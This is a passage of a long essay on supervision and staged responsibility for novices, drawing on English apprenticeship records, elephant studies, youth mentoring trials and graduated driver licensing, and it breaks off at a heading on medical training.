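The rule was also narrow. It let a 14-year-old row as long as someone else was in charge, and restricted only rowing unsupervised. The sons of landsmen had to wait an extra year, presumably because they had less experience than watermen's sons, who had grown up around boats. Age was still a rough substitute for skill, since a clumsy 17-year-old met the requirement without having to pass a test like the one modern drivers take.

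The same Act required masters to live where the authorities could find them. To take an apprentice, a master needed a fixed home where the apprentice could live, and he had to register each change of address with the Watermen's Company. A master who broke these rules faced a £10 fine or, if he could not pay, up to a month's hard labour. If he failed to register, the company could give his apprentice to someone else.

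### How many apprentices stayed

Indentures record what people promised. Sandy (2021), in *Apprenticeship Indentures and Apprentices in Medieval England, 1250–1500*, who worked from 82 surviving examples, describes the relationships in them as idealised. To find out what happened afterwards, Wallis matched guild registers with the tax assessment of 1695, which listed the people living in each London household. He looked for 166 apprentices who should have been with their masters at the time:

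| Year of service | Apprentices expected | Found with original master | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 20 | 74% |
| 2 | 31 | 16 | 52% |
| 3 | 36 | 26 | 72% |
| 4 | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| 5 | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| 6 | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| 7 | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| All | 166 | 98 | 59% |

The figures for single years are shaky. In the seventh year, one more apprentice at home would have raised the share by almost eight percentage points. The sample also overrepresents the apothecaries' guild, whose apprentices were more likely than average to be at home.

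Minns and Wallis repeated the exercise with 1,091 apprentices in London and 2,230 in Bristol and got similar results. In London, the share at home peaked at around 70% between the sixth and twenty-fourth months and fell below 40% in the fourth year. They estimated that about 54% of apprentices in London and 57% in Bristol completed their terms in some form. Only 35% in London and 43% in Bristol became freemen, but many who finished their training didn't need to because they worked for wages or moved away.

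Some absent apprentices were still supervised. Merchants' apprentices went abroad on business, and some apprentices had moved to another master, often because the first had died or gone bankrupt. Of the London apprentices missing in 1695, 23% later became freemen. About a tenth of all apprentices died during their terms. If Minns and Wallis are right about completion, that leaves roughly a third of London apprentices who gave up their training or left with what they had learned.

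Some apprentices left early because they thought they were ready. Benjamin Bangs, a London shoemaker's apprentice, quit after three years because he "understood [his] business pretty well." He may have been right, or he may have had what Plato called double ignorance, thinking he knew what he did not. The law barred people from practising a trade without a full apprenticeship, but officials enforced it patchily. In Middlesex, which included the edges of London, they prosecuted only about 24 craftsmen a year for breaking it in the later seventeenth century.

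The master's oath was not reliable either. In 1672 the mayor and aldermen of Bristol complained that shoemakers were taking money from apprentices to let them leave and work where they liked, then presenting them as properly trained when the seven years were up. Minns and Wallis found that among Bristol-born apprentices in common manufacturing trades, the share living with their masters rose from 50% in the fourth and fifth years to 63% in the last two. Some had probably come back to make their service look regular.

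So the full seven years of supervision cannot explain how most young craftsmen avoided doing serious damage, if they did. Neither study compares the work of apprentices who left early with that of those who stayed. Early leavers may have made bad shoes, or seven years may have been far longer than shoemaking required.

### Low-risk work first

Masters went on accepting apprentices for centuries, although according to the usual account of apprenticeship, those who left early should have ruined them. In that account, a master spent heavily on training in the first years and recovered the cost later from the work of a skilled but unpaid assistant. An apprentice who left after three years would have repaid nothing.

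Wallis explains this by arguing that apprentices were useful from the start. They cleaned, made deliveries and watched the shop, then helped skilled workers, and only gradually took on difficult tasks. In 1589, London tilers' apprentices earned their masters 11 pence a day, while a basic diet cost about 2.5 pence. Because the work roughly paid for the training as it went along, neither side lost much if the other ended the apprenticeship early.

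The same order of tasks limited the damage from mistakes. A boy who swept floors in his first year could spoil very little, and by the time he cut expensive leather, he had spent years watching others do it. Because he was given riskier work only as he gained experience, this protection did not depend on his staying for seven years. If he left early, he had still spent the months when he knew least on work where mistakes could do little damage.

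Masters sometimes held back difficult work for other reasons. Thomas Hiat, apprenticed to a distiller, chemist and surgeon, complained that his master sent him out of the room during important distillations. The master replied that the final year was soon enough to learn secrets, and that an apprentice who knew them earlier would be tempted to run away. To an outsider, a restriction that protects a master's secrets looks much like one that protects his customers, but it may not end when the learner becomes competent.

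Anthropologists have seen a similar order of tasks outside Europe. Wallis describes a study of a pottery workshop in Japan in the 1980s, where an apprentice spent hours cleaning and preparing clay. She received almost no direct teaching; she watched, practised on a very small scale, and attempted complex techniques only after a long time. Apprentice minaret builders in Yemen also learned largely by watching and copying their master, with little talk.

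The studies are much later than the English records, so they cannot show that the two traditions developed in the same way. They do suggest that the order of tasks can work without an English statute or a seven-year term. They also reveal a weakness. Wallis notes that learners in such workshops rarely ask questions and get mostly reprimands as feedback. An apprentice's misunderstanding may therefore stay hidden until it shows in the work.

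### Adam Smith's alternative

Adam Smith argued in *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe*, part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), that long apprenticeships existed to limit competition and protected only masters. Limits on the number of apprentices reduced competition directly, and long terms reduced it indirectly by making training expensive. A Sheffield cutler could have only one apprentice at a time. A Norwich weaver could have two, and was fined £5 for each month he kept more.

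Smith also denied that long training kept bad goods off the market. He thought that people usually sold bad work because they meant to cheat, not because they lacked skill, and that even the longest apprenticeship was no security against fraud. In his view, buyers were better protected by the sterling mark on silver and the stamps on linen and woollen cloth, which they looked at, while nobody bothered to ask whether the maker had served a seven-year apprenticeship.

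Adam Smith proposed paying beginners from the first day for what they made and charging them for the materials they spoiled, so that they would practise with more care. An apprentice was nearly always idle, he wrote, because he gained nothing by working hard. Even watchmaking could be explained in a few weeks, although manual skill took longer to develop. The master would lose seven years of unpaid work, and the beginner might later earn less because he would have more competitors, but the public would get cheaper goods.

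Evidence from the weaving trade supports him. *The Industrial Revolution* prints an employer's testimony, given while the statute was still law, that a youth of 16 to 18 could learn to weave in twelve months. He thought his workers with seven years' experience were no more competent. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since he believed enforcing the statute would cut the business to a tenth of its size. But terms also fell from six or seven years to about four across many English trades as the guilds weakened in the later eighteenth century, which suggests that seven years was more than most crafts needed.

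Smith also thought that farming required much more judgement than most town trades. A metalworker uses the same tools on much the same materials every day, while a ploughman has to allow for the weather, the soil and the health of his horses. The statute did provide for farm apprentices, but nobody needed an apprenticeship to become a farmer. Lawmakers had therefore required the longest training for the work that Smith thought needed it least, which counts against the view that apprenticeship was meant to develop judgement.

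His alternative works only if the beginner can pay for his mistakes. A young weaver who ruins a length of cloth can pay for it out of a few weeks' wages, and will learn from doing so. But a boy who overturns a boat on the Thames and drowns a passenger, or an apothecary's apprentice who poisons a patient, cannot make up for the death, so making him liable leaves most of the loss with the victim. A stamp or mark cannot help either, because the customer receives the service before anyone has inspected it.

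Smith may also have been too quick to dismiss a link between apprenticeship and honesty. The economic historian Jane Humphries, whom Wallis quotes, argues that completing an apprenticeship marked a man as trustworthy and dutiful. An apprentice had many chances to steal during seven years in a household, so never doing so was some evidence of honesty. But the Bristol shoemakers sold proof of apprenticeship to people who had not earned it, and a youth who behaves well while his master is watching may behave differently when he has his own shop.

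Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rules in 1814. Apprenticeship survived as a free contract, with no general rule about its length or the number of apprentices in a workplace (Cowman, 2014, *Apprenticeships in Britain c. 1890*). Employers and apprentices evidently found the training worthwhile even without the legal monopoly.

### Whether guilds spread skill or protected incomes

Historians still argue over Smith's view of the guilds. Sheilagh Ogilvie largely shares it. In Wallis's summary, she regards apprenticeship mainly as a device for shutting out competitors, and the guilds as "neither necessary nor sufficient for ensuring craft skills." S. R. Epstein argued that craft skills were hard to learn and that guilds made it possible to teach them. In his account, a master would hold back training if an apprentice could leave as soon as he became useful, and guilds reduced that risk by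 enforcing contracts. The economists David de la Croix, Matthias Doepke and Joel Mokyr have since argued that apprenticeship helped to spread skill.

The London figures count against Epstein's explanation, since guilds that lost so many apprentices were not enforcing contracts very well. Apprenticeship also existed in places without guilds, including colonial North America. But London may have been unusual. In Antwerp, 95% of apprentice tinsmiths and plumbers finished their terms in the eighteenth century, compared with at most 27% of apprentice artists in the sixteenth.

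One can reject Epstein's view of guilds and still accept his view of apprenticeship. LSE's *How the model of apprenticeship helped to reshape the English economy* (2025) summarises a later book by Wallis, who used the records of 750,000 apprentices to argue that apprenticeship spread skill but guilds were not central. Apprenticeship opened trades to young people whose fathers could not have taught them. Fewer than one master in ten trained more than five apprentices, but a few trained many. The clockmaker Thomas Tompion trained 23, and one of them, George Graham, trained 16 more.

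Guild rules often served both purposes from the beginning. According to British History Online's *Introduction* to apprenticeship in medieval London, the city's shoemakers decided in 1271 that an apprentice had to be of good character and could not work at the trade until his term was over. He also had to pay 40 shillings for his teaching and 25 to the poor of the guild, which must have kept out many honest boys who could not afford the fees.

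The dispute over guilds is about incomes and economic growth, so it doesn't settle how much harm they prevented. A limit on apprentices that masters adopted to protect their incomes could still have made workshops safer, since a master can watch two apprentices more closely than ten. But the limit also gave masters a reason to take on extra apprentices in secret, and guild officers could not hear complaints from apprentices they did not know about or check their training.

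## What older companions change in the young

A contract and the law gave a master authority over his apprentice. He also kept the apprentice among grown men for most of the day, and their company alone may have restrained the youth. If so, people could get some of the effects of apprenticeship without indentures, oaths or beatings.

### Boys and men in preindustrial societies

The broadest evidence comes from a 1991 book on adolescence by the anthropologist Alice Schlegel and the psychologist Herbert Barry. They began with a standard sample of 186 preindustrial societies, from bands of hunters to ancient Rome. Coders read ethnographic and historical accounts of one community in each society, and found enough information to record how adolescents lived in 181 of them. Schlegel (2009) summarises the results in *Cross-Cultural Issues in the Study of Adolescent Development*.

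In most of these societies, boys spent most of their waking hours with men, usually at work. The main exceptions were societies where boys went off together to hunt or herd. Boys everywhere had friends their own age, but mostly met them in their free time, away from adults or at the edge of a group of men.

Schlegel and Barry found that boys misbehaved more in societies where they had little contact with men, especially men from outside their own household, and where adults put little emphasis on productive skills. They recorded antisocial behaviour only where a community expected it of its adolescents, so one thief was not enough. Of the 54 societies with enough information about boys, 24 had such behaviour, most commonly theft (nine societies) and violence (seven).

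Men usually taught those skills, so the data cannot easily show whether the men's company or the work kept boys out of trouble. The cause could also run the other way, since men may avoid boys who steal from them. The 54 societies are also less than a third of the sample. Ethnographers may have written nothing about boys' behaviour when it was good, but Schlegel warns that a lack of reports does not prove that boys behaved well.

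Boys were also more violent in societies where the men often broke the rules, so the benefit of men's company probably depends on how the men behave.

### Orphaned elephants at Pilanesberg

South African park managers accidentally left a group of young male elephants to grow up without mature bulls, an experiment no researcher could run on boys. Kruger National Park had culled its herds and sent some of the orphaned calves, all under ten years old, to Pilanesberg National Park.

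Adult male elephants periodically enter musth, a state of raised sex hormones and aggression in which they look for mates. They normally first enter it at about 28 years old, but the Pilanesberg males did so at about 18. *Role of delinquent young "orphan" male elephants in high mortality* (Slotow and van Dyk, 2001) reports that their first musth already lasted as long as an older bull's. Between 1992 and 1997 these young males killed up to 50 white rhinos. Slotow and van Dyk estimated this total from old records. They could confirm killings in 1994 and 1996, and inferred the earlier ones from the pattern of deaths.

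The biologist Rob Slotow described the attacks in an interview reproduced in Living on Earth's *Delinquent Elephants* (2026). Elephants and rhinos often meet at water holes, where they threaten each other until one leaves. Slotow believed that the rhinos at Pilanesberg were giving way as usual, but that the young bull elephants chased and gored them.

In February 1998 the park brought in six older bulls from Kruger. About eight months later the first of them came into musth. The young residents' musth periods grew shorter, and the killing stopped. In *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park*, Slotow, Balfour and Howison (2001) attribute this to the dominance of stronger bulls, whose presence suppressed musth in the young ones.

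If that explanation is right, the older bulls restrained the young ones without teaching them anything about rhinos. A young bull that is not in musth is less aggressive, whether or not it has learned to leave a retreating rhino alone. If the older bulls had died the next year, the young ones might have gone back into musth and started killing rhinos again.

Slotow also described a slower process that does involve learning. In a normal population, a young male's musth periods start short and lengthen over the years. While in musth, he meets bulls that can beat him, and so learns to back down from fights he can't win. The Mail & Guardian reported that wounds had appeared on the young Pilanesberg males after the older bulls arrived, and Slotow thought the older ones might be disciplining them. The rapid change in musth fits suppression better than learning, but both may have happened. Removing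 the older bulls after some years would have distinguished between the two explanations, but it would have put the rhinos at some risk.

Pilanesberg had no comparison group, and before the older bulls came, staff had already shot the males they found nearest to dead rhinos. According to Slotow, Balfour and Howison, each shooting stopped the deaths until another young male matured and came into musth. Some of the worst killers may therefore have been dead by 1998. The known killings had also come in bursts about two years apart, so a few months without killings after the older bulls arrived would have been weak evidence that they had helped.

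### A second park

Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park, also in South Africa, had the same problem. Its founding elephants, brought in from 1983 onwards, were all young orphans from Kruger's culls, and in 2000 the oldest males were only about 25. By October 2001 elephants had killed 58 white and five black rhinos there. These are minimum figures, because scouts gave a cause of death only for carcasses they found within about a week of death.

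The deaths increased sharply in June 1999, and 21 rhinos had died by the end of that year. In May 2000 the park brought in ten older elephant bulls, some as old as 45. Scouts recorded no killings from September 2000 to May 2001, two in June 2001, and none from then until October.

Elephants killed 57 rhinos in the 51 months from June 1996 to August 2000, slightly more than one a month. At that rate, about 16 would have died in the next 14 months, but only two did. The season can't explain the difference, because most killings happened between July and December, and the 14 months included most of that period in both years.

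This is better evidence than one park could provide, but there was still no control group. The managers acted after the worst year on record, when some improvement was likely anyway. Slotow and colleagues also estimated that as few as four elephants could have done all the killing. If so, the deaths were far from independent, and a change in two or three animals for any reason could have produced most of the drop in deaths.

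They recommended older bulls for every park with the same problem, but only two or four for a population of fewer than 75 elephants and six for a larger one. They kept the numbers low because large bulls destroy big trees such as marulas.

### Elephants that had grown up normally

Later researchers asked whether older males also affect the young in populations that people have not disrupted. For *Reduced older male presence linked to increased rates of aggression*, Allen, Croft and Brent (2021) filmed 281 male elephants at five places along the Boteti River in Botswana, where nearly all the elephants are male. They divided the film into ten-minute periods and noted which other males were present in each.

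When alone, adolescent male elephants were more likely to show both aggression and fear towards non-elephant targets, such as vehicles and other animals. Males of every age were less aggressive towards these targets when more bulls over 25 were nearby. The number of younger males nearby made no such difference.

Allen and colleagues left males in musth out of the analysis, so the older bulls cannot have reduced this aggression by suppressing musth. They suggest that older bulls may instead police the others' behaviour, or that their presence may make the others feel safer. They expected policing to also reduce aggression between the males, and a greater sense of safety to reduce fear, but they found neither effect.

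The study was observational, and it counted head-shaking and spread ears as aggression, as well as charges. Allen and colleagues allowed for season and place, but older bulls may choose quieter moments to visit the river. The study also cannot show how much real danger the older bulls prevent.

Older males also guide younger ones. Allen, Brent and colleagues (2020), in *Importance of old bulls*, put cameras on seven elephant paths in the same park and recorded 1,264 sightings. Males aged 10 to 15 travelled alone in only 9% of sightings, compared with 27% for those over 25. When males walked in a line, the oldest group was the most likely to be in front. The researchers think older bulls may lead largely passively, by going where they want to go and tolerating the younger ones behind them. An adolescent could learn the way to water by following an older bull that isn't trying to teach him,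 much as apprentices in some workshops learned by watching.

A particular elder may matter more than the number of elders. O'Connell-Rodwell, Berezin and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, watched 34 males at a water hole in Namibia over five seasons. The two things that changed other males' behaviour most were the presence of the most dominant and best-connected male and the presence of young males. Bulls in musth made surprisingly little difference. Because the study had only one such leader, it cannot show whether his rank, his friendships or his temperament had the effect.

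### Volunteer mentors

Researchers can test the effect of an older companion more rigorously in children than in elephants, because they can choose at random which children get a mentor. Big Brothers Big Sisters, the largest mentoring organisation in the United States, pairs children, mostly from poor single-parent families, with adult volunteers. Each pair usually meets two to four times a month, for three or four hours each time, for at least a year. Staff encourage volunteers to be a friend to the child and not to try to change the child's character.

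This arrangement is very different from an apprentice's life in his master's house. Even 16 hours a month is less than 4% of the time a child is awake, and the volunteer has no power to punish. A mentor who reduces fighting or theft must therefore do so mainly by changing how the child behaves when the mentor is away, rather than by watching the child.

Researchers published the first large trial of Big Brothers Big Sisters' community-based mentoring in 1995. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that later paid for the second trial, gives the main results in its *Evidence Summary for Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,138 applicants aged 10 to 16, from eight agencies, either to get a mentor at once or to wait 18 months. By the end, 6% of the mentored group had started using illegal drugs, compared with 12% of the waiting group. The mentored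 group also reported hitting someone an average of 1.8 times in the past year, compared with 2.7 times in the waiting group.

But the researchers measured 48 outcomes and found significant benefits in eight. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results out of 48, about half of them in the wrong direction, so luck probably does not explain all eight, though it could explain any one of them. The mentored group reported less hitting but no less fighting, stealing or damage to property, which makes the result for hitting harder to trust. More than twenty years later, the mentored group was more likely to have gone to college (61% against 51%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many had been in prison.

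The second trial set out to measure crime. DuBois, Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effects of the Big Brothers Big Sisters*, enrolled 1,358 young people at 17 agencies and followed them for four years. They named four main outcomes in advance:

| Outcome at four years | Offered a mentor | Control group | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
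| Violent behaviour | 29.6% | 43.0% | Yes |
| Repeated substance use | 18.2% | 31.4% | Yes |
| Property offences | 26.4% | 34.1% | No |
| Arrest | 9.4% | 13.4% | No |

These figures compare everyone offered a mentor with everyone in the control group. About a third of those offered a mentor never received one, so the effect of having a mentor may be larger.

The first three rows come from reports by young people and their parents, while the arrest figures come from official records. Fewer of the programme group answered the questions about violence (75%, compared with 84% of the control group). That gap alone probably does not explain the result, because even if the response rates had been equal and every extra respondent had been violent, the programme group's rate would have been about 37%, still below the control group's 43%. A child who likes a mentor may also hide bad behaviour out of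 gratitude, which no calculation can correct for.

The arrest figures avoid both problems but are imprecise, because the researchers obtained records for only about 73% of the sample. The four-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so mentoring could have prevented a good many arrests or none. DuBois and colleagues suggest that missing records and bias in whom the police arrest may have hidden an effect. They mention two other recent mentoring trials that measured arrests or court charges. In both, the difference favoured mentoring but was not statistically significant.

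The results also changed over time. According to Arnold Ventures' *The Results Are In*, after 18 months young people with mentors were 54% less likely to have been arrested, but no less likely to have committed violent or property offences. At four years, they were less likely to have committed these offences, but no less likely to have been arrested. The early arrest figures came from surveys, which may explain part of the change. An effect on violence could take years to appear, but it is hard to see why arrests should fall first.

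DuBois and Herrera have both worked as paid consultants for Big Brothers Big Sisters and sit on its research committee, which DuBois chairs. They disclose this and state that the organisation had no control over their conclusions.

Their surveys give some clues to how mentoring might work. The programme group reported more self-control, fewer friends who got into trouble and more involvement from their parents. In an account by the University of Illinois Chicago, DuBois also proposes a simpler cause, that a child benefits from knowing somebody wants to spend time with them purely for enjoyment.

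### The average effect of mentoring

A meta-analysis of 70 studies, with more than 25,000 young people, was described in Youth Today as showing that mentoring works modestly well for a range of problems, with an average benefit of about 0.2 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen young person with a mentor would do better than one without about 56% of the time. Programmes with more boys had larger effects. Across 48 studies, programmes that taught skills suited to a particular problem had more than twice the effect of those that relied on friendship alone, which suggests that company is only part of what helps.

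The evidence on crime is weaker. Lakshminarayana (2022), in *Mixed Methods Systematic Review of Mentoring*, found that mentoring reduced reoffending by 20%, but that behaviour and attitudes got slightly worse on average, though not significantly. Lakshminarayana had low confidence in 78 of the review's 86 studies. The newer Big Brothers Big Sisters trial's finding on substance use goes against an earlier analysis of six studies, which found no significant effect, according to CrimeSolutions.

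### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

One of the oldest trials produced the most worrying result. In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a Boston physician, planned a programme to prevent delinquency in Cambridge and Somerville, two industrial cities in Massachusetts. He believed that a steady friendship with a good adult could keep a boy out of crime. The staff matched boys in pairs by age, intelligence, home background and temperament, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. Only some of the boys were already difficult.

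The programme ran from 1939 to 1945, and the counselled boys took part for about five years on average. Counsellors visited them roughly twice a month and arranged tutoring, medical care, club memberships and summer camps. The other boys received nothing from the programme. The final comparison included 253 pairs.

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men some thirty years later and reported the results in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978). The two groups were about equally likely to have a criminal record, but the counselled men were more likely to have committed a second crime, to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and to have died young. They did not do better on any measure McCord compared. Yet about two-thirds of them said the programme had helped them, and some believed it had saved them from a life of crime.

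That contrast matters for the newer trials because it suggests that people's gratitude for a mentor is poor evidence that the mentor did them good. A randomised trial that traced nearly every participant is also much harder to dismiss than the elephant cases. Still, McCord examined many outcomes, so chance could account for some of the differences. Welsh and colleagues checked death records in 2019 and found no significant difference in mortality over the men's lives, so the early deaths did not develop into a lasting gap.

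McCord suggested four ways the help could have done harm. The boys may have come to depend on their counsellors and coped badly when the programme ended. They may have picked up middle-class values that caused conflict at home. They may have come to expect more from life than they later got. Or the attention may have led them to see themselves as people who needed help. All four fit the results, and the records are not enough to tell which is right.

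### When the company includes other boys

Another explanation is that the adults did little harm themselves but put the boys among others who encouraged them to misbehave. It has received more attention because researchers could test one of its predictions. In *When Interventions Harm* (1999), Dishion, McCord and Poulin looked at the summer camps and found most of the damage among boys whom counsellors had sent more than once. When these boys were compared with their uncounselled matches, the counselled boy alone turned out badly about ten times as often as his match alone did.

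Dishion and colleagues had also filmed adolescent boys talking with a friend. In some pairs, when one boy talked about breaking rules, the other laughed, and the first boy then talked about it more. The researchers called this deviancy training. Boys in those pairs became more delinquent over the next few years. In a separate experiment with high-risk adolescents, those assigned to group sessions meant to improve their self-control later smoked more, and their teachers reported more delinquency. Laboratory studies found that an audience of peers increased risk-taking mainly when the peers favoured risk.

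The evidence from the camps is indirect, since nobody observed what the boys did there. Counsellors also chose who went back, and may have chosen boys who were already getting into trouble. Matching the boys at the start doesn't remove that problem, because two matched boys can start to behave differently before the second summer. Weiss and colleagues (2005) reviewed group treatments for antisocial young people and found little sign that the treatments generally did harm.

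If the peer explanation is right, an adult who brings troubled boys together can do more harm than one who meets them separately. But groups of boys need not be dangerous. In the mid-1990s Schlegel observed a class of 15 apprentices at an electronics firm in Frankfurt. Within weeks they had formed a ranking that lasted two and a half years. The boy who was best at the work became the leader, while the most assertive at first ended up in the middle. The weakest apprentice was often the target of jokes, but the better ones helped him with his work.

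## Permission in stages for drivers and doctors

Watermen's apprentices on the Thames could row under supervision before the law let them take sole charge of a boat. Many governments now treat new drivers similarly, and hospitals do the same with new doctors. Under this staged permission, learners gain freedom step by step, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. Researchers have measured what happens when drivers and doctors move up a step, which nobody did for watermen.

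### From learner's permit to full licence

Road crashes killed 22,997 people aged 15 to 19 in the United States between 2015 and 2023, according to *Sex and racial/ethnic disparities in motor vehicle crash fatalities among U.S. Teens*, and more than half of them were driving. To reduce such deaths, American states began in 1996 to adopt graduated driver licensing, which has three stages:

| Stage | What the driver may do | What the rules still forbid |
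|---|---|---|
| Learner's permit | Drive with a licensed adult in the car | Driving alone |
| Restricted licence | Drive alone | Driving late at night, carrying several young passengers, or both |
| Full licence | Drive at any hour with any passengers | Nothing beyond ordinary traffic law |

The passenger limit keeps friends out of the car during part of the maturity gap, when company can make a driver more willing to take risks. But drivers advance through the stages with little evidence that they are ready. A learner usually reaches the second stage by waiting some months and passing a road test, and the third mainly by getting older.

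In most states the special rules for new drivers end at 18, so they don't apply to many beginners. About one American driver in three gets a first licence at 18 or later, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Older Novice Driver Crashes in New Jersey* (2017).

### The first months alone

Pnina Gershon and colleagues (2018) used in-car cameras and software to record 90 teenagers in Virginia from the start of the learner's permit through the first year of driving alone. *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*, a release from NICHD, the American child health institute that led the study, reports that crashes and near-crashes were eight times as frequent in the first three months after licensing as in the last three months on the permit. Risky driving, such as sudden braking and hard turns, was four times as frequent.

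The study followed the same people before and after the change, so differences between cautious and reckless teenagers can't explain the jump. Gershon and colleagues also recorded 131 parents driving the same cars on similar roads. The learners had 1.67 times as many crashes and near-crashes as the adults, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In their first year of driving alone, they had 6.5 times as many as the adults.

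This could mean that supervision works, since an adult in the next seat kept beginners nearly as safe as experienced drivers. It could also mean that safe conduct under supervision is poor evidence of safe conduct without it. An examiner who had watched only the last three months on the permit would have had little warning of how beginners drove in the next three. For example, boys and girls drove equally riskily as learners, but boys took more risks than girls once they were alone.

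Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, explain how a supervisor can hide a learner's weaknesses. The adult chooses when and where to drive, and the learner behaves differently with the adult there. A parent may also spot a cyclist before the teenager does. The jump after supervision ends therefore reflects a loss of both restraint and help, and the study cannot show how much each contributed. The teenagers drove more riskily in daylight and on dry roads than at night or in the wet, which suggests they could be careful when they saw a reason to be.

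The eightfold figure includes near-crashes, and there were few actual crashes. Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues, in *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers' Crash Risk During the First Year*, counted nine during the learner period of the same study. In the first year of driving alone, there were 49 that damaged property or were serious enough to report to the police. Allowing for distance driven, the crash rate in that year was only about 1.6 times the learner rate. The nine may include trivial bumps that the 49 leave out, so the counts are not quite comparable, but the gap in actual crashes may be much smaller than eightfold.

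The teenagers probably learned more from experience than the researchers thought. Their rate of crashes and near-crashes did not fall during their first year driving alone, which the researchers took as a sign that they were not learning much. But studies of far more drivers find that crashes fall fastest in roughly the first six months and then more slowly for years.

### Practice that includes mistakes

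Supervised driving did give some clues to later crashes. Ehsani and colleagues found that learners who made more abrupt manoeuvres with a parent in the car had 19% more crashes in their first year of driving alone, while those who practised on a larger share of days had 39% fewer. Both figures compare learners near the 75th percentile on the measure with learners near the 25th.

Surprisingly, learners who made more errors in their first ten hours of practice, such as losing control of the car, later had 54% fewer crashes. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that learners learn from mistakes that are not catastrophic. Parents who allowed more errors may also have taken their children onto harder roads. The result needs confirming, because only 28 of the 82 drivers who completed the study crashed, 49 times in total, and the researchers tested about two dozen possible predictors.

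The evidence on whether more practice helps is mixed. In this group, total distance made no clear difference. Ehsani and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which learners who practised for about 120 hours later had 46% fewer crashes than those who practised for about 50, though people who choose to practise that much may be more careful anyway. Laws that require practice look less promising. Masten (2011), in *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, found 11% more teenage drivers in fatal crashes in states that required 50 to 60 supervised hours than in states that required none. He called the pattern surprising, and two further checks did not explain it. One possible explanation is that parents sign for hours that never took place.

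### Fewer deaths at 16, perhaps more at 18

Masten's dissertation grew into a widely reported paper with Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall. They compared fatal crashes across all the states between 1986 and 2007, before and after graduated licensing. The State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report* (2011) reprints their summary, which gives these figures for programmes that limited both night driving and passengers:

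| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Change with a strong programme | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |

The percentage rise at 18 is smaller, but it starts from a higher rate. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the researchers estimated that weaker and stronger programmes together had prevented 1,348 fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers since 1996, but that there had been 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds.

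Masten calculated that three-stage programmes had kept a net 470 teenage drivers out of fatal crashes over twelve years, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm. The paper's results support a more cautious conclusion. For all four ages combined, strong programmes were associated with 3% fewer drivers in fatal crashes, but the uncertainty ranged from 8% fewer to 3% more.

Masten thought the most likely reason for the rise was that some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules. He told CBS News that the system gave them an incentive to do this. The 18-year-olds on the road would then include more beginners who had not been required to go through the supervised stage. *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011) also points out that the new rules delay driving alone by at least six months, so young people have less time to learn from it before they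 turn 18.

These explanations call for different remedies. If teenagers are waiting to escape the rules, a state can extend the rules to older beginners, as New Jersey does. But if the rules leave teenagers with too little experience of driving alone by 18, extending them could move the extra crashes to a later age.

Foss, Masten and Martell (2014), in *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure*, looked for the effect in the records of more than 1.6 million new drivers in California and North Carolina. People who started at 18 did not crash more often after graduated licensing began than before. Foss and colleagues took this as evidence against a problem at that age, but if more people wait until 18 to start, the number of crashes at that age can still rise even though each beginner is as safe as before. The share of new drivers who were 18 rose from 7% to 12% in North Carolina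 and from 11% to 15% in California.

Surveys differ on why teenagers wait to get a licence. CBS News described one in which a quarter of 18-year-olds without a licence mentioned the hassle of the requirements, while Foss and colleagues cite another in which teenagers rarely gave the rules as a reason.

A later study by Motao Zhu and colleagues casts more doubt on the rise itself. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that they found little association between the laws and either how far 18-year-olds drove or how many fatal crashes they had per mile. Among 17-year-olds, fatal crashes fell by 17%, but only because they drove less. Among 16-year-olds, about half of the reduction that Zhu's team found came from better driving, according to Foss and colleagues.

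So the fall at 16 is well supported, but the rise at 18 is uncertain. Much of the benefit comes from keeping beginners off the road, or off it at dangerous times, rather than from making them better drivers. Masten found 20% fewer 16-year-old drivers in fatal crashes where they could carry at most one teenage passenger for at least six months, and 19% fewer where night driving restrictions began at 10 pm or earlier.

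### Beginners at 16 and 18 in Ohio

A newer study gives more credit to preparation. In Ohio, applicants under 18 must hold a permit for six months, take 24 hours of lessons, drive for eight hours with a professional instructor and practise for 50 hours, ten of them at night. None of this applies at 18. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed people who first took the state's road test in 2018:

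| Age at first licence | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year |
|---|---|
| 16 | 130 |
| 17 | 158 |
| 18 | 180 |
| 19–20 | 156 |
| 21–24 | 131 |

The 16-year-olds had 19% fewer crashes than the 18-year-olds, even after Walshe and colleagues adjusted for neighbourhood income and education, time on the permit and test results. If maturity were all that mattered, the 16-year-olds should have done worst.

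The comparison has weaknesses. Families who can pay for lessons at 16 may differ from others in the same neighbourhood, and the records do not show how far anyone drove. The younger drivers also had to obey first-licence restrictions, so they may have crashed less partly because they spent less time in risky conditions. A randomised trial in Pennsylvania should help show how much training contributes. According to its published plan, *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, researchers will assign 999 learners to lessons with a professional instructor, online training in spotting hazards or an unrelated online course, and then compare their crashes.

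### Entrusting one medical task at a time

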